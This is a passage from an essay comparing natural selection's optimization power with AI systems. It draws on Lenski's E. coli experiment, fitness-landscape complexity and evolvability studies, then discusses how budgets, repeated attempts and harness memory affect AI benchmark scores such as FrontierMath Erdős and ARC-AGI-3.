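The best evidence on how these effects combine comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes the routine. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where the cells multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, until they run out of glucose. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive. To measure fitness, they grow two strains together and compare their growth rates, telling the strains apart by colony colour.

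Fitness has risen in a way that fits a simple curve:

$$w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}$$

Here $w$ is average fitness relative to the ancestor, and $t$ is the number of generations. On this curve, fitness has risen by 46% after 10,000 generations and 72% after 60,000. Each further tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by about 1.24, and the curve has no upper limit. An alternative curve that levels off at about 1.70 also fits the earlier data well, but the unlimited curve fits much better.

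Lenski and colleagues tested the two curves with more than 1,100 competitions, using nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by an average of 5.1%, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the unlimited curve and 1.3% from the limited one. After 60,000 generations in an almost constant environment, the populations were still improving, though far more slowly than at first.

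These gains are relative to a competitor in the same flask. *The stagnation paradox* points out that an evolved strain does not necessarily grow faster than its ancestor when each is alone. The evolved populations produced fewer cells than the ancestor when grown separately under the experiment's conditions, although the cells were larger.

Three of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than the ancestor's. They had the highest fitness of the nine, but the difference was modest. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, their fitness rose 5.9% on average, against 4.7% for the other six. Clonal interference probably explains part of why the extra mutations didn't raise fitness more. The three populations also had more harmful mutations, and each new beneficial mutation tends to raise fitness less in a strain that is already fit.

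### The flask that ate citrate

The medium also contains a large amount of citrate, left over from a 1950 recipe. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, but after about 31,500 generations, some cells in one of the 12 populations could. A duplication of a stretch of DNA had placed a citrate transporter gene next to a switch that was already on. By generation 33,000, descendants with further mutations were using all the citrate and had taken over the flask.

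Lenski's group then ran replay experiments, reviving frozen cells from different points in this population's history and letting them evolve again to see whether the ability would return. It rarely did, and never in cells from before generation 20,000. It returned more often in cells from later samples, so something in the population's history had apparently made the ability more likely to evolve.

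Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, looked for the reason by inserting an active copy of the transporter gene into older strains. The gene gave an advantage of only about 2% in the strain where the ability first evolved, and it seems to have given the original ancestor an advantage of perhaps 1%. But it was harmful in 11 of 23 strains from the generations in between, and it cut fitness by more than 20% in five of those 11.

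They concluded that the first step toward the experiment's largest improvement was available from the start, but that other mutations with larger advantages drove it out. Later, some lineages changed in ways that made it harmful. It succeeded only in a lineage where it was useful again, and only after general progress had slowed enough for a variant with a small advantage to survive until further mutations improved it.

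Some biologists doubt that the long wait reveals much about evolution in general. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor reports that another team obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* sooner under different conditions, and considers the resulting dispute more about semantics than science. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, used that work to question whether Lenski's result depended on a rare sequence of historical events. The waiting time does depend on the conditions. In Lenski's flasks, a cell that used citrate poorly still had to compete for glucose every day. But the conditions don't explain why the replays succeeded more often with later cells, since they were the same in every replay.

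The experiment is still running, and no second population has evolved to eat citrate. According to Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025), the experiment moved to the University of Texas at Austin in 2022 and has since returned. Barrick reports in *Return of the coli* (2025) that his team restarted it in Michigan on 10 September 2025 at 82,000 generations, and a colleague froze the generation 82,500 samples that November.

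### Quick eyes and unreachable peaks

A well-known calculation suggests that a camera-like eye could evolve easily, although this seems much harder than evolving the ability to use citrate. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) started with a flat patch of light-sensitive tissue and assumed that selection always favours sharper vision. The patch sinks into a pit, the opening narrows and a lens forms. According to a Stanford University page on eyes, the whole change takes 1,829 steps of no more than 1% each, which compound to an 80-million-fold change. At the model's rate, which *The Evolution of Complex Organs* gives as 0.005% per generation, this takes about 364,000 generations. If each generation lasts a year, there has been time for eyes to evolve 1,500 times, according to the Stanford page.

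The calculation estimates how fast evolution would proceed along a path where every step is an improvement. It doesn't test whether mutation would supply those steps. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* notes that people sometimes wrongly call the model a simulation. A later project, *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, varied the assumptions and got preliminary results that support the original estimate, but it warns that considering only the eye's geometry may be a limitation.

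The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev reached a much less encouraging result about adaptation in general. In a 2019 paper in *Genetics*, he argued that some fitness landscapes are more like mazes than mountains. Biologists had long worried about populations getting stuck on low peaks, but according to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, no evolutionary process can reach even a local peak on these landscapes in a feasible time.

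Kaznatcheev had already proved a version of this in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013). He used a standard model in which each of $n$ sites has an effect on fitness that depends on its own state and on $K$ other sites. If $K$ is 0, as in the 20-site example, a population that moves uphill one mutation at a time reaches the peak in at most $n$ steps. If $K$ is 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps, where $c$ is a positive constant.

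Paths become long when a population has to make temporary changes. Suppose *ABc* is fitter than *abc*, but *A* and *B* are each harmful on their own unless *C* is present. The population may be able to gain *C*, then *A* and *B*, and finally lose *C*, with fitness rising at each of the four steps, to make two lasting changes. In the hard landscapes, detours like this multiply. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, built such a landscape from groups of eight sites linked in a chain. Although each group interacts only with its neighbours, every uphill path from a certain start is exponentially long.

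If each group doubles the number of steps, 50 groups, or 400 sites, would require about $10^{15}$ steps. Kaznatcheev cites Lenski's estimate that as few as 100 useful point mutations spread in the first 20,000 generations of the *E. coli* experiment. At that pace, a population in Lenski's flasks would need about 80 trillion years to take that many steps.

Kaznatcheev and Volgering note that other algorithms can efficiently find the highest peak on landscapes with such a simple structure. An engineer with a full description of the landscape could therefore calculate the answer, while a population moving uphill could not reach it in the lifetime of the universe. But Kaznatcheev also showed that, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient method can find even a local peak on every landscape with $K=2$. Engineers would fail there too, so selection's failure on those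 landscapes is not evidence that it lacks intelligence.

Nobody knows how many real landscapes are hard. The proofs concern the worst cases, and the complete landscapes biologists had measured by 2013 covered at most six sites. Theoretical results are mixed. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, found that on many landscapes, even those with broad slopes, the time needed to find a new function grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) identified a large class of landscapes on which moving uphill works quickly.

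Nilsson and Pelger's result is compatible with Kaznatcheev's, because an eye can be useful without being at a fitness peak. Populations that never reach a peak would also be expected to make steady gains like those in Lenski's flasks. But Lenski and colleagues derive the same curve from clonal interference and diminishing returns, so the trend doesn't show that the bacteria are on a hard landscape.

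### What to divide by

The citrate-eaters took 31,500 generations, or about 15 years, to evolve. If a full flask holds about 500 million cells, that population went through more than two trillion cells, and all 12 populations together went through nearly 30 trillion. Fifteen years is not long for a major innovation, though a species with 25-year generations would need almost 800,000 years to go through as many generations. But one success in nearly 30 trillion trials is a terrible record. Leon and colleagues put the key gene into two dozen strains, but they were copying a solution the bacteria had already evolved.

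Counting organisms instead of generations can also reverse a ranking, as it did for the blind sampler in the 20-site example. In the earlier table, a population of 10 billion acquires the 3% variant in about 1,500 generations, while a population of a million takes 2,600. But the larger population uses about 6,000 times as many organisms.

Evolution's scale looks most extreme when measured in computation. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated that evolution had performed about $10^{41}$ operations on the way to human intelligence, as one guide to how much computation advanced AI might need. The research institute Epoch AI put the training of Grok 4, a large model of 2025, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. A training run 1,000 times larger would still use 200 billion times fewer operations than Cotra's figure for evolution. However,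 the two totals cover different work, since evolution started without brains, while Grok 4 learned from text that people had already written.

Cotra's figure also counts the activity of animals' nervous systems, and it isn't obvious that this should count as part of selection's computation. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, at two per second. Selection makes only one update in that time, and without culture everything the brain has learned is lost at death. Pope calls this a "shockingly inefficient" use of computation. It would be inefficient for a programmer who had to pay for the computation, but an animal's brain also finds food and avoids predators, so its operations don't serve only to test its genes.

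Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom gave a further reason not to rely on the total in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Observers can do the calculation only on a planet where intelligence evolved. If one in 1,000 planets like the early Earth produced intelligent life, the average number of operations per success would be $10^{44}$, but observers on that planet would still count $10^{41}$. They thought that abilities that evolved separately in other lineages, such as learning in octopuses, offer a partial check, because our existence did not depend on them.

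A biologist could find out whether births or generations limit a given population by halving its size, doubling the number of generations and seeing whether it adapts as far. In the table, the populations of 10,000 and one million need roughly similar numbers of births to acquire the variant, about 1.7 and 2.6 billion, so the number of births is close to being what limits them. In the largest populations, extra births hardly help, and the limit is the number of generations.

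A comparison with a human designer also depends on its purpose. A doctor worried about drug resistance needs to know how many years it will take, and someone copying evolution on a computer needs to know how many operations it will take. For intelligence, the most relevant measure is probably sample efficiency, the improvement per candidate tried, because thinking can replace trials. The 1.7 billion births in the smallest population also test mutations other than the one variant. If 100 equally good mutations were available, each would take about 17 million births, which is still far more prototypes than any engineer could build for a 3% improvement.

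## Whether selection can prepare for the future

An engineer needs few prototypes partly because she can reject most of her ideas before building them. A population can't do that, yet some populations produce useful mutations so readily that they seem prepared for what comes next. Whether this is foresight depends on how we define the word. Foresight can mean representing a future outcome, as Gaudí did when he pictured a tower before anyone built it. It can mean testing options in a model before acting, as a chess player does when she thinks through the likely replies to a move. It can also mean producing new variants biased towards what worked before. A burglar who tries the most common key shapes first will open many doors quickly without picturing the inside of any lock. In the strict sense, foresight is acting now on a representation of the future, so biased variation isn't foresight,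 though it can have similar results.

Definitions of intelligence that mention planning require a represented outcome and some way of trying options in a model. Dennett denied that selection is intelligent on the grounds that it represents nothing, and critics who say that selection has no goal would also look for a represented outcome. Legg and Hutter count only rewards, so they require none of these abilities. Yudkowsky doesn't require them by name, but a process that can neither test options in a model nor bias its variation will need many more trials, and so will look inefficient. Dearborn asked only for the capacity to profit by experience, so biased variation could be enough to meet his definition. Chollet's definition requires more, because the bias would also have to help with tasks that the population had never met.

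### A five-metre detour

The recurrent laryngeal nerve connects the brain to the larynx, or voice box. The left nerve runs from the skull into the chest, loops under the main artery leaving the heart, and climbs back up the neck to the larynx. McGill University puts the detour in humans at about 10 centimetres. The tallest giraffes have necks of up to 2.4 metres, and their nerve is nearly five metres long, according to *A Monument of Inefficiency* (Wedel, 2011). In the dinosaur *Supersaurus*, whose neck was probably at least 14 metres long, the nerve would have been over 28 metres.

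Futurism's *Evolutionary Proof* explains that in fish-like ancestors, the nerve went directly from the brain, past the heart, to the gills. Embryos of four-limbed animals still form the nerve behind the arteries near the heart, before the neck develops. As the neck grows, the heart moves down into the chest, and its arteries pull the nerve along. In an animal with hardly any neck, this did almost no harm. Each extra centimetre of neck then added about two centimetres of nerve, a minor drawback if a longer neck was useful. No step was a bad one, but in giraffes the steps added up to a detour of more than four metres.

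An engineer who planned to lengthen the neck would have moved the nerve to the other side of the artery first, while the change was small. To do that, she would have needed some representation of the long neck, such as a drawing, that showed the problem. Selection could favour a rerouted nerve only if it helped the short-necked animals that had it, and it would have helped them very little.

Rerouting the nerve later would help a giraffe more, but "evolution cannot go back to the drawing board", as Richard Dawkins put it. Selection can only use the variants that mutation produces, and surgeons' records suggest that mutation doesn't produce the right ones. *Surgical anatomy of the recurrent laryngeal nerve*, a review of 60 studies, found a direct nerve on 0.78% of right sides and on no left sides. A survey cited in *Left Nonrecurrent Laryngeal Nerve* found that 86.7% of right-sided cases occurred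 with a misplaced artery to the right arm, which leaves nothing to pull the nerve down. Wedel reports that direct left nerves occur in people whose organs are reversed left to right, and that their right nerve makes the detour instead. These variants don't combine into a direct route on both sides, which no known four-limbed animal has evolved. Wedel thinks the detour is probably too deeply built into development to change.

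Selection has made the long route work better. Giraffes have thicker, better-insulated fibres in this nerve, which carry signals faster and make up for some of the extra length.

The nerve is good evidence that selection does not represent outcomes or test them in a model. It is weaker evidence about biased variation, because selection never rewarded these lineages for rerouting nerves, so there was no such history to bias their variation. Engineers also get stuck with old designs. A bank may run decades-old software because replacing it is risky, but its managers can decide to accept a bad year in return for a better system afterwards.

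### Goals that keep changing

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, simulated populations in which selection did repeatedly reward one kind of change. The populations were made up of logic circuits with four inputs, *x*, *y*, *w* and *z*, each on or off, and one output. A circuit's fitness was the fraction of the 16 input combinations for which its output was correct. One goal was to switch on if *x* differed from *y* or *w* differed from *z*. The goal could change every 20 generations, for example to switching on if *x* matched *y* or *w* differed from *z*. That change reverses the correct output for eight of the 16 combinations. For comparison, other populations evolved towards one fixed goal.

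Within a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could adapt to a returning goal with one or two mutations, often in a single generation. Populations evolved under a fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations. The populations with changing goals adapted faster because their circuits had evolved one part for *x* and *y*, another for *w* and *z*, and a third to combine the results, so a single mutation could convert one part without changing the others. The fixed-goal circuits did their original task well but lacked this separation, so mutations more often disturbed several functions at once.

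Returning to an old goal requires only memory. To test whether a varied history also helps with new goals, Parter and colleagues mixed the two kinds of circuit in equal numbers and set goals that neither had encountered. Descendants of the circuits with a varied history took over in about 70% of runs when the new goal changed one part to an unfamiliar function, and in about 75% when it combined familiar parts in a new way. When the goal was a randomly chosen rule, each kind took over about equally often. In a second model, in which RNA molecules had to fold into particular shapes, a varied history helped with new combinations but not significantly with new parts.

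There are 65,536 possible rules for four inputs, but only 520 can be broken down into a result for *x* and *y*, a result for *w* and *z*, and a way of combining the two. All the changing goals came from these 520. If a population's mutations produce such rules more often, they must produce others less often, because the probabilities of all possible mutation outcomes add up to 1. The bias helps if the next goal is one of the 520, but a rule drawn at random has less than a 1% chance of being one. Generalization therefore requires the future to share some structure with the past. Humans face the same limit, since their experience can't help them predict events unrelated to it.

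The circuits that adapted quickly were larger than necessary. When the goal stopped changing and smaller circuits had even a slight advantage, the populations lost much of their adaptability within a few tens of generations.

### Remembering too much

Even when the past and future share a structure, a population may retain the wrong information from its past. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated a network of genes that controlled the development of an insect-like body with four features, such as forewings and a tail, each present or absent. There were eight possible targets, with each body and its exact opposite counted as one. Selection favoured three of them in turn. The researchers then started the network from thousands of random embryos to see which bodies it tended to produce.

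The result depended on how quickly the environment changed. When the target changed every two generations, the network settled on a compromise that matched none of the three targets. When the target changed every four million generations, the network produced only the first. When it changed every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three and, less often, three others that selection had never favoured, but no rate of change produced all eight.

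Kouvaris and colleagues compared this to overfitting in machine learning, where a program fits accidental details of its examples and does worse on new ones. If wings and a tail happen to occur together in all past targets, a network that links them will reproduce those targets well but seldom produce wings without a tail. In the simulation, the match to unseen targets improved at first and then got worse, while the match to past targets kept improving.

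Programmers can reduce overfitting by adding noise to the examples or by penalising complicated models. In the simulation, noise in the targets delayed overfitting, and a moderate fitness penalty that favoured fewer connections between genes prevented it. With that penalty, the network produced all eight bodies after selection for only three. When the penalty was too high, the network stored nothing useful.

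This is the sort of learning in gene connections that Watson and Szathmáry proposed, and it worked even though a mutation survived only if it raised fitness in the current environment. Kouvaris and colleagues point out that learning systems don't "see into the future" either. However, the penalty on connections worked so well partly because the body's four features were independent. If some had been useful only in certain combinations, a strong bias towards fewer connections could have removed useful links.

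Populations can also become more adaptable by mutating more, without storing anything about past environments. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2025) studied both routes in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*. According to Cowing's *How Evolution Got So Good At Evolving* (2025), higher mutation rates helped in entirely new environments, while stored alternatives helped in ones the populations had faced before.

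### Bacteria that had to keep switching

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey reported that real mutations can become biased in a useful direction too. They spent three years studying *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can take two forms in still broth. One form makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface, while the other makes no cellulose. Each form creates conditions in which the other does well.

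The researchers kept four sets of eight lineages. They started every culture from a single colony of one form, so the other form could appear only through a new mutation. Mat-builders had six days to produce the other form, and non-mat-builders had three. If the researchers found a colony of the required form, they used it to start the next culture, and the lineage had to switch back. If they found none, they declared the lineage extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. Cells therefore competed within each culture, while lineages competed on how reliably they could switch. Without the replacements, all four sets would have died out early.

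One set died out at the 48th switch. In two others, lineages with damaged DNA repair took over, and their mutation rates across the genome were at least 300 times higher than before. Only the remaining set evolved a site that mutated quickly while the rest of the genome did not.

The site is in a gene that normally prevents mat-building. Cells read genes three DNA letters at a time. When a copying error duplicated a seven-letter sequence near the start of this gene, it misaligned every later group of three, so the gene stopped working and the cell became a mat-builder. Losing the extra copy switched the cell back. Gaining two more copies did too, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three.

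Repeats also make further errors of this kind more likely, since the two strands of DNA can slip and pair up one repeat out of place. These errors were several hundred times as common in a strain with two copies of the sequence as in the ancestor, and more than 10,000 times as common with six copies. This gene accounted for 306 of the set's 520 switches, and changes in the number of repeats caused 186 of those. Once switching by repeats became common, the share of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

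The site took a long time to evolve. The gene had first accumulated 24 other mutations, each of which switched the cell to the form it needed at the time. Some weakened the gene's protein, and later ones compensated by making the cell read the gene more often, eventually 30 times as often as the ancestor did. Frequent reading makes DNA more prone to errors, so the duplication became more likely. No mutation in this history had to spread because of what it would make possible later.

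The researchers then started 32 lineages from a strain with one extra copy, using smaller populations and allowing only 24 hours for each switch. Lineages that made the first switch by losing the extra copy all died out at the next switch. Those that gained copies survived, and after ten switches the lineages had eight extra copies on average.

Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) presents the experiment as a challenge to the idea that evolution is blind. In Scimex's *How evolution can improve the ability to evolve* (2025), the researchers say more cautiously that mechanisms that "seem to confer evolutionary foresight" can arise "without violating the principles of evolution". Their wording is better because the repeat makes switching more likely but doesn't determine when a cell switches. Mutants of both forms keep appearing, and the conditions determine which multiply.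 If the researchers stopped alternating which form they selected for, the lineages would go on producing the unwanted form. Past selection has biased their variation toward two useful forms without giving them a representation of the next environment.

### Adaptation or by-product

Many biologists doubt that selection often favours evolvability, because the benefit comes later than any harm. Suppose a gene variant raises the chance of a mutation that increases fitness by 3% from one in a million births to ten in a million. In the next generation, this increases the average number of offspring by less than 0.00003%. If the variant also causes harmful mutations that reduce fitness by 0.1%, the immediate harm is about 3,700 times the immediate benefit.

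A gene variant that makes useful mutations more likely can still spread if a carrier gets such a mutation and the carrier's descendants take over. In bacteria that don't exchange genes, all those descendants inherit both the variant and the mutation. In a sexual population, a rare variant on a different chromosome has only an even chance of staying with the mutation in each generation. After ten generations, the two will still be together in only about one in 1,000 lines of descent. Selection for evolvability should therefore be weakest in species like ours.

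*Wanted: A population genetic theory of biological noise regulation* argues that indirect selection can raise evolvability without foresight, but only when the gain from useful variants outweighs the harm from bad ones. Otherwise, selection reduces variation. This answers the objection that such explanations require foresight, but it doesn't show how often the gain is large enough.

Evolvability could also be a by-product of something useful now. *Beyond Darwin* suggests that it may come from the ability of bodies to adjust to growth or to changes in diet and surroundings. For example, nerves lengthen to stay connected as a body grows, so a mutation for a longer neck in giraffes did not need a matching mutation for a longer nerve. This flexibility made long necks easy to evolve, but it also preserved the detour in the giraffe's nerve.

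Other explanations do not require selection for adaptability. *Evolvability Is Inevitable* proposes that if lineages differ in evolvability, the more evolvable ones will spread into more ways of life even through drift alone. *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness* lists several traits that make organisms more evolvable and argues that most appear to have arisen without direct selection. The population geneticist Michael Lynch is a prominent critic of adaptive explanations for complexity. A reviewer's comment in *Mitochondrial DNA, chloroplast DNA and the origins of development in eukaryotic organisms* names him as the main advocate of giving more weight to chance in populations. According to *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, drift begins to alter the course of evolution in populations of fewer than about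 10,000, where an advantage as slight as the one in the example would have little effect.

Wagner (2022) found little experimental evidence that evolvability is an adaptation. Akst, in *Evolvability, observed*, reports an earlier result from Lenski's bacteria, in which the most successful strains were those with the greatest potential to adapt further. This shows that evolvability can affect which strains succeed, but not that selection built it up over many steps.

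*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* says that the *Pseudomonas* experiment proves evolvability is more than a by-product. By Sober's definition of "selection for", the experiment does prove this for that one set of lineages, since those with the repeat left more copies of themselves *because* they switched more reliably. The simulation by Kouvaris and colleagues had only one lineage, so evolvability could not be selected for, and the ability to generalize was a by-product of selection for current fitness. Evolvability can therefore be selected for or arise as a by-product, and we can't tell from these experiments which is more common.

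Barnett and colleagues call their procedure "contrived" and expect such strict selection between lineages to occur only to a limited extent in nature. Rainey, in *Thinking about evolvability in terms of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, says the experiment imposed on lineages the properties they need to evolve as units. The best natural parallel is probably bacteria that cause disease. They must survive repeated attacks by immune systems, often after passing through very small populations, and their genomes contain many similar mutable sites. The case for selection between lineages is much weaker for most animals and plants.

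A population whose variation improves with experience meets Dearborn's definition of intelligence whether that ability is an adaptation or an accident. Neither explanation implies that the population has a representation of the future.

### Evidence of anticipation

A test for anticipation has to give the population some clue to what is coming, since even an engineer could not prepare for a condition chosen at random after she finished her work. One could grow one group of bacteria in salt concentrations that rise in regular steps, and a second group in the same concentrations in shuffled order, ending at the same level. Before exposing either group to the next concentration, the experimenter would count how many new mutants in each group could grow at that concentration. If the first group produced more of these mutants, but no more of other kinds, its variation would be following the trend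 and not only repeating old solutions. The circuits of Parter and colleagues could not have shown this, because the circuits' goals changed at random.

Even this result might have a simple cause. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, lineages that had gained repeats were more likely to gain further ones. If a similar repeat increased salt tolerance, gaining more repeats could extend a trend without any representation of that trend.

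Stronger evidence would be a variant that reduces fitness now but spreads more often than expected by chance, and does so only when a coming change will make it useful. For example, a direct laryngeal nerve would have spread among the giraffe's ancestors while their necks were still short, even though it reduced their fitness at the time. An experimenter would have to rule out other benefits of the variant, as well as the possibility that past selection had favored the same sacrifice in the population's ancestors. Ordinary selection theory gives no reason to expect such a result. If it occurred, biologists whose definition of natural selection includes a "no teleology" condition could no longer use that term for the process.

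## What this means for measuring AI by optimization power

An AI system, like a population of bacteria, can reach an impressive result through a good method or a huge number of attempts. Lenski's populations went through nearly 30 trillion cells before one population began to eat citrate, but nobody could tell that by looking at the citrate-eaters. Optimization power measures how improbable a result would be without the optimizer, and it doesn't count the attempts either. Someone who scores an AI system by results alone therefore can't tell whether a high score reflects a good method or many attempts.

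### One model on two budgets

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems associated with Paul Erdős. All were unsolved in August 2026, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them as significant and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

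Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, which solved three fewer problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
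| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The three extra problems all cost more than $300 to solve. In the benchmark run, the two successes cost $218 and $247, so with a $200 limit Astra would have scored zero, like the other models. As with the 20-site genome, a curve of results against budget would be more informative than any single score.

The repeated attempts are better evidence of a good method. A blind sampler that found a rare solution once would almost certainly fail the next time, but Astra solved problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four. Luck may have played a larger part when it solved a problem once in three attempts. Astra made another 172 attempts on problems it never solved.

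Those failures account for most of the cost. The cheapest solutions to the five problems cost $1,586 together, less than 1% of the total. If Epoch AI had published only those five attempts, Astra would have appeared to cost about 1/140 of what it did. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Dennett made a similar point about evolution, whose failed designs we no longer see.

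An equal budget also controls for the amount of search. After an unreleased OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May 2026, The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that, without evidence that earlier models would fail, the success "could just be a function of search". It added that a mathematician had reproduced the result with a publicly available model. In Epoch AI's benchmark, Astra solved two problems, while four other models with the same budget solved none. This suggests that Astra's method is better, though two problems is a small difference.

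First Proof (2026), which tests AI on mathematics problems whose solutions are known but unpublished, gives a clearer contrast. It reported in October that Astra alone had solved seven of ten research problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888, about 50 times as much. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 to run, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. ProofCouncil cost slightly less, so money can't explain its lead over the Kimi system, though higher spending may well explain much of its lead over Astra alone.

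Dollars are an imperfect measure of resources. Epoch AI calculates each model's costs from its maker's standard prices, so a price cut could raise a model's score without any change to the model. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the price of a solution should also include failed attempts and some of the cost of developing the model. Failed attempts belong in the price. Development costs, like the cost of a graduate student's education, matter when measuring what it took to get this far, but matter less when estimating what the next proof will cost.

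*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists solutions from all sources to 17 of the 68 problems as of 29 October 2026. Many came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month, which Epoch AI lists separately from its benchmark runs and its own further attempts. The 17 solutions are a larger contribution to mathematics than Astra's two, but we can't compare that number with Astra's score without knowing how many attempts the solutions took and what those attempts cost.

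### What belongs to the system

A score can also change greatly with the software around a model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

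A larger budget does not explain this difference, because the 99.9% run cost less (about $19,000) than the 62.7% run (about $26,000). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. That is 34 percentage points higher than its score with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already objected to its low scores. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

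OpenAI has a good argument for including memory. If every child in the parent-and-child method started from a random genome instead of its parent's, the method would become a blind sampler and need about 8,000 times as many tries. Nobody would measure natural selection that way, because heredity is one of the conditions that define it. If people normally use a model with its memory features, it is reasonable to score the model with those features on.

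But the score then measures the model and its memory features together, and rival models should be tested with their own memory features too. TNW reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and that TNW made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

Tools raise the same question. In another harness, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to navigate, then added others to fight and to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It seems fair to credit a system with tools it made during the test, and to count tools it already had as part of its starting position. By this rule, selection in the *Pseudomonas* experiment deserves credit for the fast-mutating site that evolved over three years, but not for the DNA-copying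 machinery the bacteria had at the start.

Costs also depend on what we include. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. If we count only the price of electricity equal to the energy their brains used, the cost falls to 0.067 cents, about 19,000 times less. The same machine could be far cheaper than a person if we count the person's pay, but far more expensive if we count only the energy their brain used.

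### Counting experience and prior knowledge

In 2019 François Chollet, who devised the original ARC test, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. His definition accounts for the system's prior knowledge, the experience it needs and how much the tasks differ from what it has already seen. Skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because a programmer can build it in or the system can gain it through unlimited practice. ARC Prize now defines artificial general intelligence similarly, as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do.

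ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by how few actions a player uses in the game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum effort setting used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. It still doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

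Counting actions measures experience separately from thought, since Astra can reason at length before a move without using any extra actions. Natural selection would do badly on this measure because it can test a candidate only by acting it out. Suppose a game requires ten correct moves in a row, with five choices each time, and gives a reward only at the end. There are nearly 10 million possible sequences. If selection acted on whole sequences, with only the final reward as fitness, it would need about that many attempts on average, because every losing sequence would have the same fitness. A human player might see a door open after the third move and conclude that the first three were right.

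Prior knowledge complicates the comparison. A *Pseudomonas* lineage with the fast-mutating site switches form readily, but on Chollet's definition this is a skill it has already acquired. To measure its intelligence, an experimenter would have to give it an unfamiliar task and count the births it needed to adapt. Parter and colleagues came closer to such a test with their circuits, whose varied history helped them with some new goals but not with randomly chosen ones. On this evidence, selection scores low but above zero.

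Astra's prior knowledge is also hard to subtract. ARC Prize designs its games to require only basic knowledge that everyone has, but a model may have learned general puzzle-solving methods from far more text than anyone could read. Astra's small number of actions shows that it learns efficiently now, but not that its whole history, including training, was efficient.

### Counting failures before success

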